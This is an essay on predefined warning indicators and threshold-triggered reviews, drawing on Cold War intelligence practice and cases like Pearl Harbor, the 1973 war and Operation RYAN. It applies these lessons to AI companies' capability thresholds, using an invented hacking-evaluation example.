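# Predefined indicators and thresholds for triggering reviews of AI capabilities

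## How warnings fail and what a triggered review is

Indicator-based warning is a way to guard against surprise. People who fear an event list in advance the developments that would suggest it is coming, and decide what they will do if those developments appear. Intelligence services kept such lists during the Cold War to watch for a Soviet attack. AI companies, researchers and lawmakers now do something similar for the capabilities of AI models. For example, a company might promise to reassess its security once one of its models passes a certain test of hacking skill. Several companies have published such policies, called safety frameworks.

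Setting indicators and thresholds in advance is a response to people's habit of explaining away unwelcome signs. People can usually find a harmless explanation for such a sign, and because most of these signs do turn out to be harmless, the habit is hard to fault at the time. Whether writing the signs down beforehand can stop people from explaining them away depends partly on where warnings fail, because they can fail in other ways too.

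### The warning chain

In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) borrows a four-step account of warning from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. The steps are collection, interpretation, communication and response, and any one of them can fail even if the others succeed. An intelligence service may miss an enemy's action, or analysts may misinterpret what the service has collected. Their interpretation may not reach decision-makers, or decision-makers may receive it and choose not to act, or do the wrong thing.

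A warning can fail at collection, as it did in Israel in 1973. The head of Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with air strikes, but Egypt had quietly dropped that plan and prepared a ground crossing instead. A warning can also fail at interpretation, as it did at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Radar operators on Oahu picked up approaching aircraft an hour before the attack, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

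The clearest case of a break in communication is the Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which Ikani (2025) reconstructs from public records in *Beyond the Binary*. Dutch intelligence got inside the hackers' network in 2014 and told the US National Security Agency in 2015, and the agency told the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent called the DNC's switchboard and reached the help desk. A DNC employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a mild memo. The DNC did not fully cooperate until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published some 20,000 emails in July.

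*Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a paper from the CIA's own centre for the study of analysis, treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a case of failed response. Davis concluded from the public record that intelligence gave a general warning of a major al-Qaeda attack, and that officials received and believed it but took no protective measures to match. Ikani is more critical of the officials, arguing that top decision-makers had built their security policy around missile defence and that warnings about terrorists did not resonate with them. Davis partly allows for this, suggesting that officials may accept a warning at one level without committing to it as they would to a conclusion of their own.

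### Signals, noise and degrees of failure

The best-known study of the interpretive link is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes before the attack, so ignorance does not explain why the warning failed. Roberta Wohlstetter explains the failure by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are the pieces of evidence that point to the coming event. They included decoded cables and ship movements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Noise is the mass of conflicting or mistaken information around them. Some of the noise in 1941 pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

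In 1941, nothing marked which reports were signals and which were noise. Roberta Wohlstetter wrote that there was evidence to support "all the wrong interpretations of last-minute signals", a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor*, and those interpretations looked wrong only afterwards. In his foreword to her book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government. If that's right, collecting more information won't solve the problem and may well add noise. To make a list in advance, however, people have to decide what would count as a signal before they know which answer they would prefer.

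Ikani objects to simply calling Pearl Harbor a failure. She grades a warning process on a five-step scale, from full success to complete failure, with separate grades for analysis (whether anyone understood the threat in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and politics (whether those people took it seriously). She grades her three worked cases as follows.

| Warning process | Analysis | Process | Politics |
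|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Covid-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| US, Russian interference in the 2016 election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU, Russian annexation of Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

These are one scholar's judgements, based on 23 public records, and she picked the cases to illustrate the scheme. But the American row shows a limit on what any list of warning signs can do. The analysts in that case knew what the Russians were doing. A better list would not have got the FBI past the help desk, though a rule about who must be told what, and how soon, might have. Ikani's *Heed the warning* (2026), a later paper for NATO's staff college, places the decisive problem even later in the process. She finds that in Kabul in 2021, Ukraine in 2022 and Niger in 2023,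 the allies failed to turn their differing views into a consensus on which NATO could operate.

Grading by degrees also changes what counts as success. Although Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ikani rates the American warnings to Washington beforehand a success, because the people who needed them got them in time, understood them and accepted them. Conversely, if leaders heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. So we can't judge a warning system only by counting the disasters that followed its alerts.

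### Four failures that a list might counter

People who hold a strong assumption can explain away almost any amount of contrary evidence. In 1973, Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep into its territory. Insiders called this assumption "the Concept". British planners made a similar but milder mistake before Covid-19. They prepared for influenza, and the 2018 national risk assessment scored the impact of a flu pandemic at five out of five and that of a newly identified infectious disease at three. Indicators fixed in advance should help, because an analyst who has already agreed that a certain sign would matter will find it harder to dismiss that sign when it appears.

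Copple, however, describes the Concept itself as an informal checklist. It helped mislead Israeli analysts, who took the missing aircraft and missiles as proof that everything else they saw was harmless. A list can safely be used to decide when people must look, but not when they can stop looking.

Slow change is harder to notice than a sudden jump. In a 1979 essay, Wohlstetter called dangers of this sort "slow Pearl Harbors". Egypt exploited something close to this before the 1973 war. From the late 1960s its army held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops each autumn and see it as routine. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, then publicly announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. None of this looked alarming compared with the year before. A written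 numerical threshold lets analysts compare activity with a fixed level as well as with the previous year. Such thresholds may help in the same way with AI models that improve a little with each release.

Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody assembles it. In Hawaii in 1941, the Navy withheld from Army intelligence its war warning of 27 November and its discovery that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes. The Army withheld from the Navy a theory, later proved wrong, about coded phrases in Japanese weather broadcasts. Both services were under orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible. A shared list of indicators helps because one person has to fill in every line and can see when several change at once. But that person needs access to the evidence, and the secrecy rules of 1941 would have kept it from them just as they kept it from the Army.

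People also ignore alarms when earlier ones came to nothing. False alarms had lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor. In 2013 and early 2014, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their EU colleagues about Russian intentions in Ukraine, but the colleagues attributed the warnings to the two men's reputation as hawks. Eight years later, the French and German governments discounted American warnings of an invasion, partly because they remembered American claims about Iraq. With a threshold set in advance, the messenger's reputation doesn't matter, because a reading counts whoever reports it. But if the threshold repeatedly triggers false alarms, people will start to ignore it too.

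### The parts of a triggered review

In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found little agreement on what "warning" means and recommended phasing out the usual split between strategic and tactical warning. The split is still useful for AI. Tactical warning, in Davis's sense, concerns who will strike in a specific incident, where and when. Strategic warning comes before any harm is under way, early enough to prepare for it or prevent it, and Davis ties it to changes in a threat that call for reassessing one's readiness. Most of what people want from AI indicators is strategic warning.

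An indicator is a development named in advance as worth watching for, and an indication is evidence that it has actually occurred. For example, "the enemy moves its field hospitals forward" is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the tents is an indication. A threshold is the reading of one indicator, or of several together, at which some action must follow. A miss is a danger that sets off no alert, and a false alarm is an alert with no danger behind it. Lead time is the time between the crossing of a threshold and the arrival of the danger.

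A threshold-triggered review is an assessment that named people must carry out once a threshold is reached, with its outcome left open. To set one up, somebody has to settle five things:

1. what to watch;
2. how to measure it;
3. where the threshold lies;
4. who must review, and by when;
5. what the review may decide.

Suppose an AI company, an invented one, worries that its models may soon be able to break into well-defended networks without human help. It decides to watch how long a hacking task its models can finish alone. To measure this it uses a capability evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do: 120 tasks, each of which professional hackers have done against the clock. The result is a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at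 tasks that take a professional ten hours. (It does not mean that the model works for ten hours.)

Before each test, staff spend three weeks on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the model's best performance. The company runs the whole procedure on any new model trained with more than twice the compute of the last model tested, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The threshold is a 50% time horizon of forty hours. When a model reaches it, the head of security and two outside experts must begin a review within five days and deliver a written finding within thirty more days. They may leave things as they are, order more tests, restrict access to the model or postpone its release.

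Suppose a model's horizon is now measured at forty-six hours. An engineer points out that a dozen of the tasks resemble published exercises, which the model probably saw in training. She may well be right. Her remark might have settled the matter informally if there were no trigger, but the trigger means reviewers have to drop the dozen tasks, recalculate the horizon and put the result in writing. Suppose it falls to thirty-one hours and they close the review without restricting anything. The engineer's explanation is still accepted, but only after people accountable for the decision have checked it.

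The false alarm in this story took a few people some weeks of work. The same procedure could also have produced a miss. If the staff had skimped on elicitation, a model capable of fifty-hour tasks might have scored twenty-five hours, and no review would have started. Ikani, citing work on the Tet Offensive of 1968, writes that warnings lose value after a certain point because defences take time to mobilise. If the company's review can take thirty-five days and better security another ninety, a forty-hour threshold is useful only if the danger arises at least 125 days after a model crosses it.

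### Triggering a review and triggering an action

The company could instead have set a rule that access to the model stops at forty hours. That would be a tripwire, a threshold tied in advance to a specific protective action. A tripwire leaves no room to explain the reading away, as people have done with past warnings. But someone must be confident beforehand that the reading will justify the action, and must still be willing to accept the consequences when the threshold is reached. In 1973, Israeli leaders hesitated to mobilise partly because mobilisation would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, whereas a review of the evidence would have had neither effect.

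It is also hard to get people to agree on a tripwire. Copple sat in on a planning session at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning", a sign that would convince everyone a war was about to begin. After more than ninety minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. Copple advises planning on ambiguous evidence instead of waiting for such a sign. A review suits ambiguous evidence because people who could never agree on what would justify shutting down a model may still agree on what would justify examining it for a month. The threshold for a review can therefore be lower, which gives more lead time.

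A review cannot make anyone act on its findings. Two British exercises in 2016 tested the country's readiness for a pandemic, and the report on one of them, Exercise Cygnus, found it insufficient for a severe outbreak. The exercise also revealed poor sharing of information across government, and a parliamentary inquiry found the same fault in 2021, after Covid-19 had arrived. A review can also fail because of who conducts it. Had Israel convened one in September 1973 and staffed it with believers in the Concept, they would probably have concluded that Egypt was only holding an exercise. A review's value therefore depends heavily on who sits on the panel and on what happens if the panel does nothing. The invented company could, for instance, add a rule that if the reviewers issue no written finding within their thirty days, access to the model stops until they do.

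## How Cold War analysts built and tested indicator lists

From 1950 to 1975, the Watch Committee, a group of senior American intelligence officers, met at least once a week to decide whether the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack. The committee relied on written lists of indicators. Several people who worked with the lists wrote frankly about what the lists could not do, in documents that were secret at the time.

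### From a checklist to a committee

The American lists grew out of a British one. After Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, analysts in London and Washington began looking for signs that the Red Army would take Berlin next. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (Sayle, 2025), the British gave a checklist to the Americans, who apparently expanded it to 112 indicators, and the British Joint Intelligence Committee then cut that version to 81. In late 1949 the body that coordinated the American agencies asked each of them to name two "Check List officers" to track the evidence on each indicator and meet to discuss it.

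Within months the Army decided this was not enough. The State Department agreed, arguing that officials had to compare the items and judge them together, not just circulate them. The agencies were still negotiating a charter for a Watch Committee when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950.

State Department officials also worried that an approved set of indicators "might lead to a mechanical handling of the watching process". The Air Force soon built something close to this at its Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, where staff put a plug in a wall board for every indication they received. When an indicator had collected enough plugs, its colour changed from yellow to red and then to black. After six months the staff photographed the board and started a new one.

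When G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, saw the board in March 1954, he found that every plug counted the same. It was easy to show a new airfield but almost impossible to show a political situation, and plugs accumulated without anyone reconsidering the old ones. He reported that the whole board could turn black and there might still be no war. Huntington Sheldon, the CIA official then redesigning the American system, also thought the method unsatisfactory, but his committee recommended a centre modelled on the one in Colorado. The National Indications Center opened that year as the Watch Committee's permanent staff.

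### What belonged on a list

Thomas Patton (1959), in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, described the system from the inside. He defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets "must take before they are ready for hostilities". To find such actions, he and his colleagues asked five questions:

1. Which steps must the Soviets and their allies take to prepare for a major war in the near future?
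2. Which of those steps would they take only, or most probably, after deciding to fight?
3. Given what the agencies can collect, what information will count as evidence that a step is under way?
4. In a crisis, what separates a precaution from preparation for a deliberate attack?
5. What would show that Soviet leaders were in the process of deciding, possibly about war?

The word "must" in Patton's definition matters because the absence of a step would show very little if the Soviets could attack without it. If the step was unavoidable, proof that they had not taken it would show that they were not ready. But an unavoidable step can also be routine. An army has to stock ammunition before a war, and it does so in peacetime too, which is why Patton also asked which steps would follow a decision to fight. The ideal indicator is an action that an attacker cannot avoid and nobody else has reason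 to take, but few such actions exist.

By the 1970s the definition had loosened. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, calls an indicator a step that the enemy "should or may take". Lists built on that definition can be longer and catch more, but the absence of any one step is weaker evidence that no attack is coming. Israeli analysts erred in the other direction in 1973 with the Concept, their assumption that Egypt must have certain weapons before it would attack, when Egypt was willing to fight without them.

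Patton grouped the indicators into four stages. Long-range indicators were efforts to build up particular military capabilities. Medium-range indicators were steps to ready the nation or its forces in general, perhaps after a decision for war but before specific orders. Short-range indicators were the alerting and positioning of forces for a particular attack, and immediate indicators came with the attack or just before it. In practice, analysts often merged the last two. The stages ran from actions that any cautious state might take to urgent and expensive ones that implied a commitment to war, so they gave analysts some idea of how much time was left.

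He planned four kinds of list:

- a general list of the major actions to expect;
- detailed functional lists for such fields as ground forces, diplomacy, civil defence, military medicine and the weather service;
- lists for particular sources, setting out what each could notice;
- target lists, naming units and installations where certain activity, or any activity at all, would be significant.

The lists for particular sources were the most concrete. Embassy staff in Moscow could watch for closed subway stations and for fire engines missing from their usual stations. Either might confirm a suspicion that civil defence was making its last preparations. Another list covered what a traveller might see from a train window. Patton expected the full set to be massive, so he also wanted a one-page version of each list.

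He admitted that the lists often became obsolete quickly. One reason is that the other side's normal behaviour changes. Euan Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons*, written soon after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, gives the example of the Soviet navy in the Mediterranean. It had no year-round surface squadron there before 1967, but afterwards it always had one, and the squadron kept growing, so a sight that would once have alarmed analysts became ordinary. A list that is never revised therefore produces more and more false alarms, but analysts who revise it every time the norm moves lose the fixed level that was supposed to protect them against slow change.

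Indicators of a missile attack were harder to find. Patton wrote that his colleagues had found nothing really satisfactory to list, though he hoped that experience with America's own missiles would help. About a decade later, Euan Davis still thought that a surprise attack using only missiles would need so little preparation that there might be virtually no indicators. Sayle quotes an American estimate from 1954 that a full-scale attack would come with between thirty days' and six months' warning if the Soviets mobilised first, but that by 1957 there might be only a few hours' warning, or none apart from radar. The Watch Committee acknowledged that Soviet forces could attack with "little or no warning" in a statement that Air Defense Command reproduced in the manual for its own indicators system.

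### The weekly review

The deputy director of central intelligence chaired the Watch Committee, whose members were senior officers from the main agencies. The National Indications Center supported them with a staff of 25 and an intelligence officer on duty around the clock. Patton describes a weekly cycle in which the staff and the agencies screened incoming information from Friday to Monday. On Monday afternoon the staff circulated a draft agenda, and on Tuesday each agency held its own "pre-watch" meeting. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and wrote its conclusions during the meeting. Members checked these with their superiors that afternoon and sent them out. On Thursday agency heads and desk analysts commented on the draft report of the evidence. The printed report went out on Friday, when the cycle began again.

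Patton conceded that the procedure was ponderous, but he thought the repetition was useful because it gave people from different agencies practice in settling disagreements, which they could then do quickly in an emergency. The committee had sometimes delivered a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being summoned.

This review had named members and a deadline, but it took place on a set schedule rather than when a threshold was crossed. The committee did not have to issue a warning at any particular reading on any list. Patton's criteria were patterns of activity that fitted some stage of preparation for war. When analysts thought they saw one, they used the lists to work out what should come next and asked collectors in the field to look for it. A single major indicator was enough to start this search. If the expected developments appeared, the analysts moved closer to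 an alert.

Analysts graded their warnings. In the mildest, they might express only unease. In a contingent warning, they said that hostilities might be imminent if certain further things happened, and in an unconditional one, that they were convinced an attack was coming. Officials could therefore hear about a danger before anyone was sure of it, so analysts were less tempted to wait for proof. Patton thought the approach worked best against a surprise attack and less well in a local crisis, where the forces might already be in place and every military indicator positive. Only the political decision would then be missing, and that was the hardest thing to detect.

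Patton did not trust the lists alone to overcome bad assumptions. He wanted a small group of specialists to start from the hypothesis that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to attack, perhaps during a period of calm, and perhaps with less strength than Americans would think necessary. He knew that these specialists might raise false alarms, and he relied on the committee's joint discussions to restrain them. Grabo, who served the committee as a researcher and writer throughout its existence, thought that the restraint had gone too far by the early 1970s. She wrote that because so many agencies had to agree, the danger was now that judgements would be diluted and minority views suppressed.

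The committee also needed to know what American forces were doing, since a Soviet alert might only be a reaction to an American one. In 1954 the National Security Council agreed to share that information. But Grabo reports that even months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials refused to tell intelligence analysts when the American alerts had taken place.

### Ramsey and Boerner's experiment

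People had suggested to Patton that a machine could store weighted indications and give a "temperature" reading of the danger. He was reluctant because much of the information was uncertain and the weights would be even more uncertain. Four years after his article, *A Study in Indications Methodology* (Ramsey and Boerner, 1963) tested whether experts could supply such weights.

By then the National Indications Center's list had 123 indicators. The Center had defined them with some care, but there was no agreement on the range of hostile actions they might indicate. Ramsey and Boerner proposed seven hypotheses: premeditated surprise attack, pre-emptive attack, escalation from a limited to a general war, limited war, guerrilla warfare, a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and military suppression of internal conflicts. They then chose a sample of 28 indicators. Six concerned forces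 that could strike another continent, thirteen concerned other military activity, and nine concerned civilian activity such as censorship and the building of shelters.

Five people familiar with warning work judged every indicator against every hypothesis, making 196 judgements each. They used a five-point scale, on which +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, 0 that it made no difference, and −2 that it counted strongly against it.

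The judges gave similar scores on many indicators. Some differences arose only because one judge avoided extreme scores and another used them freely. On other indicators the judges agreed little or not at all, so Ramsey and Boerner asked them to write down their reasons. A few disagreements were fundamental and stayed unresolved. In other cases the judges had understood the hypotheses differently, and much of the gap disappeared after they clarified the wording and scored again.

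Ramsey and Boerner found this exercise extremely useful, and it has probably aged better than any other part of the experiment. Two analysts who disagree about whether a sign is alarming may have different events in mind, and they can't discover this from the sign alone. To make the hypotheses more precise, Ramsey and Boerner broke them into seven components: the degree of surprise, the area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets, and any diplomatic or economic measures. They described Pearl Harbor, for instance, as a premeditated surprise attack by Japan on US possessions and bases, using air and naval forces and high explosives against military installations, concentrations of forces and key support facilities, following negotiations. The scheme could generate several hundred thousand hypotheses, but they guessed that fewer than fifty were plausible.

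They next asked whether they could use the weights to distinguish between kinds of hostile action, and explained the idea with an invented table of three indicators and three hypotheses. Each cell gives the judges' average weight.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 1 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Indicator 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Indicator 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

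Each column is the profile of one hypothesis. Hypotheses 2 and 3 have similar profiles, and hypothesis 1 has a quite different one. Indicator 3 supports hypotheses 2 and 3 equally, so even a dramatic observation of it doesn't help an analyst decide between them.

The profiles can also be treated as points in space, with one dimension per indicator. The distance between hypotheses 2 and 3 is then √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0²), or about 0.7, while hypothesis 1 is about 2.7 from hypothesis 2 and 3.2 from hypothesis 3. Ramsey and Boerner plotted the points in two dimensions, using only indicators 1 and 2. This reduces the two larger distances to about 1.8 and 2.5, but hypothesis 1 is still much farther from the other two than they are from each other.

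For the real analysis they cut the 28 indicators to eight:

1. tankers and long-range bombers deployed to forward bases;
2. expanded submarine barrier operations;
3. widespread new code or transmission systems;
4. tighter military security;
5. a major standdown of the tactical air force, meaning that it grounds aircraft for maintenance;
6. consultations between leaders of satellite states and Moscow and Peking;
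7. a sudden shift to softer propaganda;
8. cancelled or curtailed foreign visits by Soviet scientists.

Each of the seven hypotheses now had a profile of eight average weights, which made it a point in eight dimensions. Using a statistical technique called canonical variates and an IBM 709 computer, Ramsey and Boerner replaced the eight original dimensions with eight new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The most informative of these was

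Z₆ = 0.13 I₁ − 0.86 I₂ − 0.34 I₃ + 0.03 I₄ − 0.04 I₅ + 0.56 I₆ − 0.45 I₇ + 0.07 I₈

where I₁ to I₈ are a hypothesis's average weights on the eight indicators, in the order listed. A hypothesis scores low on Z₆ if the judges linked it with submarine operations, new codes and softer propaganda, and high if they linked it with consultations inside the bloc. This dimension held 52% of the information in the profiles. The next, Z₂, held another 24%, which brought the total to 76%, enough to make a flat plot worthwhile.

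The two kinds of planned general attack lay on the left of the plot. Limited war, guerrilla warfare and internal suppression clustered on the right, with the diplomatic crisis nearby and escalation about midway between the two sides. The vertical axis, Z₂, had escalation at one end and pre-emptive attack at the other. Premeditated surprise attack fell between them, although Ramsey and Boerner had expected it to be beside pre-emptive attack. They suggested that the judges had been undecided about the role of deception.

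### Agreement and accuracy

Ramsey and Boerner wrote that an objective statistical procedure had corroborated their intuitions and that the validity of the approach "seems to have been established". They wanted to repeat the analysis with all 123 indicators.

The experiment established much less than that, because the computer worked only on the judges' opinions. The 76% is a share of the differences among seven profiles that the judges had supplied. Seven points always fit exactly into six dimensions, so some compression was certain. The result shows that the opinions were orderly enough to plot on a sheet of paper. The experiment did not test whether Soviet leaders preparing a surprise attack would really soften their propaganda. If all five judges had shared a false belief about Soviet habits, they would have agreed perfectly and still been wrong, much as Israeli analysts were in 1973.

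To test the weights' accuracy, someone would have had to apply them to records of past crises, with the outcomes hidden, and see whether the right hypothesis ranked first. Ramsey and Boerner used Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War only to check that their seven components could describe those events.

A reader's letter headed *Study in Indications Methodology*, in a later issue of the same CIA journal, shows how easily a plausible explanation of the plot could be wrong. Ramsey and Boerner had attributed the low position of the limited-war cluster to the tactical air force's standdown, since a limited war would probably involve tactical aircraft. The reader pointed out that the judges had counted a standdown against all three hypotheses in the cluster, which gave it a negative weight. Its coefficient in the formula for Z₂ is also negative (−1.29), so the product is positive and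 the standdown moved the cluster up, not down.

Ramsey and Boerner listed many of the weaknesses themselves. The indicators used words like "major" and "heavy" without numbers or dates. The judges had to imagine the international situation, and they scored each indicator alone, although analysts normally consider several together. The weights also didn't account for how likely each action was to occur or to be detected. Another weakness is that all seven hypotheses describe some kind of crisis or hostile action, with none for the case where nothing unusual is happening. The method might therefore have helped an analyst distinguish between dangers, but not determine whether any danger existed.

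The experiment did identify a fault in the existing practice. Ramsey and Boerner noted that analysts already compared events with patterns they expected to see before a war, but kept those patterns in their heads, and even a single analyst's pattern might change frequently. Writing the pattern down would at least let other people see when it had changed.

### Counting ticks

Grabo wrote the fullest account of what the lists were like to use. Analysts drew the items from what any country has to do before a war, what the particular country's military doctrine prescribed, and what it had done in recent crises. She thought a list might be most useful while analysts were making it, because the work forced them to study in detail how an enemy would go to war. They rarely looked at it afterward, since those who had helped write it already knew what was on it. Military attachés abroad either had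 not received the list or kept it in a safe.

By the time Grabo wrote, most lists had dropped time stages like Patton's. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, more than three months ahead, although such a move was supposedly a short-range indicator. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviets had compressed all their preparations into a few days. Reports could also arrive weeks late, making an old action look new. Grabo concluded that sorting indicators by stage in advance could be dangerous, and that analysts should judge timing from the available evidence.

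She objected most firmly to counting indicators. She wrote that the "mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning" and never would. One reason is that most of a list stays blank even before a war. A country may take only a small fraction of the listed actions, and analysts will see only a fraction of those. If a country preparing to attack takes 30 of the actions on a list of 123 and analysts detect ten, someone counting ticks would see 113 blanks and might well conclude that an attack was unlikely.

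A count also treats all indications as equal and independent. During one large exercise, a military can cancel leave, raise alert levels and move aircraft, which adds three indications to the count even though they share one harmless cause. A single report that a front-line company had received tactical maps of the territory across the border could matter more than everything else on the list. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), the unclassified version of her handbook, Grabo advises analysts to ask how often an action has happened in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. She rejects the common remark that all indicators are ambiguous, because some, such as full national mobilisation and giving commanders authority over nuclear weapons, are not.

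Grabo distinguishes a true negative indication, where analysts have good reason to believe that an expected step has not happened, from a lack of information. On a list with only ticks and blanks, a blank could mean either. A report of "mobilization, negative" is of little use unless the observer also states which parts of the country were covered and whether anyone looked at the reserve depots.

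To her, reasoning from the whole of the evidence meant combining military and political signs to work out what the other government was trying to do. The analyst had to ask whether its leaders were committed to the objective, whether force could achieve it, whether they had enough force, and whether they had run out of other options. The tool she valued most was a chronology, in which the analyst enters every odd event under the date it happened, not the date someone reported it. Events that seemed unconnected might then prove to have begun in the same week. A chronology also has room for things that nobody thought to put on a list, and in her experience every crisis produced some. But keeping one took a lot of work, so few analysts did, and in a sudden crisis there was no time for it.

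Grabo doubted that computers could replace human judgement, for much the same reason she distrusted counting. Someone, probably not senior, would have to choose which reports to enter, and might influence the result more than the policymaker did. A good deception would also supply plenty of consistent, believable evidence, and she thought a machine that weighed quantity would be more likely than a suspicious analyst to produce the wrong judgement. She did want computers to store facts that analysts would need quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, those responsible for warning could not readily find out whether "combat readiness number one" was the highest Soviet state of readiness or the lowest.

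It was hard to tell whether the lists worked, because only crises could properly test them and crises were rare. Grabo estimated that things were fairly normal about 95% of the time, so a weekly report of nothing unusual would usually be right even if its writers had received no information. She counted about a dozen crises in twenty years that were worth studying. An analyst might face one or two in a whole career.

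## What past warning cases show about lists and reviews

Because crises are rare, most of what people know about warning comes from studying a few of them closely. The five accounts below cover which indicators were present, whether a list or threshold existed, what the people reviewing the evidence concluded, and what leaders did. An attack came in four of the cases. The fifth is the Soviet Union's Operation RYAN, in which intelligence officers spent eight years looking for signs of an attack that nobody was planning.

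### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In early 1968 Alexander Dubček, the new Communist leader of Czechoslovakia, began to loosen censorship and party control. The CIA (2009) later wrote that Soviet leaders seemed to have decided to wait and hope for the best while preparing for the worst. By summer there were many indications of an invasion. Soviet units had moved to the border in May, and in July the Soviet Union called up reservists and took over civilian trucks for a large supply exercise.

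Before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Americans had the Watch Committee and its indicator list. On 2 August the CIA warned of the build-up and said an invasion could come in two weeks, according to Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*. On 20 August it noted that Soviet leaders had cut short their holidays for an emergency meeting, probably in connection with an invasion. President Lyndon Johnson, who was about to announce a summit with the Soviets, rejected that interpretation, and the troops invaded that night.

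Radio Prague based its account on some 500 documents that the CIA itself had collected and released, so its favorable picture of the agency is not surprising. The editor's preface to Grabo's book lists Czechoslovakia among the perceived failures of American warning. Both descriptions may be fair. Saying that an army could invade in two weeks describes only what it is able to do, so Johnson could have accepted that and still expected a compromise. The Soviet leaders were divided and did not decide until August, so for most of the summer there was no decision to detect.

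A rule requiring a review would have added little, since the committee was meeting anyway. It's also hard to say what a firmer warning would have changed, because NATO's governments did not intend to interfere and were trying hard not to provoke Moscow.

### The October war, 1973

Israel had two war scares in 1973. In April it received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, was not convinced and put the army on a higher alert, known as Blue-White, until August. No attack came in that time, so Zeira appeared to have been right and the alert a waste of money. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt was bluffing or postponed a real attack.

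In the autumn of 1973, Egypt massed troops by the Suez Canal under cover of its yearly exercise, and Syria moved tanks and artillery towards the Golan Heights. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying home the families of its advisers in both countries. Israel's closest equivalent to a threshold was the Concept, its belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had certain weapons, and Egypt did not yet have enough of them.

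Prime Minister Golda Meir reviewed the situation with ministers and generals on 3 October and again on 5 October. At the second meeting Zeira could not explain why the Soviet families were leaving, but he still considered war improbable. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert, but the reservists, who made up most of Israel's strength, stayed at home. Early the next morning the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from an Egyptian source that war would begin that day. Meir approved a large mobilisation and rejected a first strike. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

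Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found in 1974 that military intelligence had received plenty of warning information but misread it because its analysts clung to the Concept. The commission also criticised Zeira for assuring the army that he would give it enough notice to call up the reserves. The army had planned on at least 48 hours' notice, so its defence depended on a promise that Zeira could not be sure of keeping.

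American analysts made much the same mistake. In a December 1973 post-mortem, the US intelligence community called its own conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong", although it found that collectors had supplied enough information to justify a warning. The Watch Committee held a special meeting on the morning of 6 October, Washington time, after the fighting had begun, and still found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

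### Operation RYAN

RYAN stands for the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the operation at a conference in May 1981, telling his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. Soviet leaders calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO was to deploy in Europe in late 1983 would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, so any useful warning would have to come before the launch.

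The KGB already had a computer model for part of this work. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model. The board advised the American president, and its report remained secret until 2015. The model, in use since 1979, held 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, chosen from the factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the results reportedly went to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, once a month.

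The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. This met several requirements of a well-designed threshold, since it had a number, regular readings and people with a duty to report. But the model measured relative strength, and the KGB assumed that an America with overwhelming superiority might be inclined to attack. Even if a score of 45 was a fair comparison of the two economies and arsenals, it was not evidence of what anyone in Washington intended.

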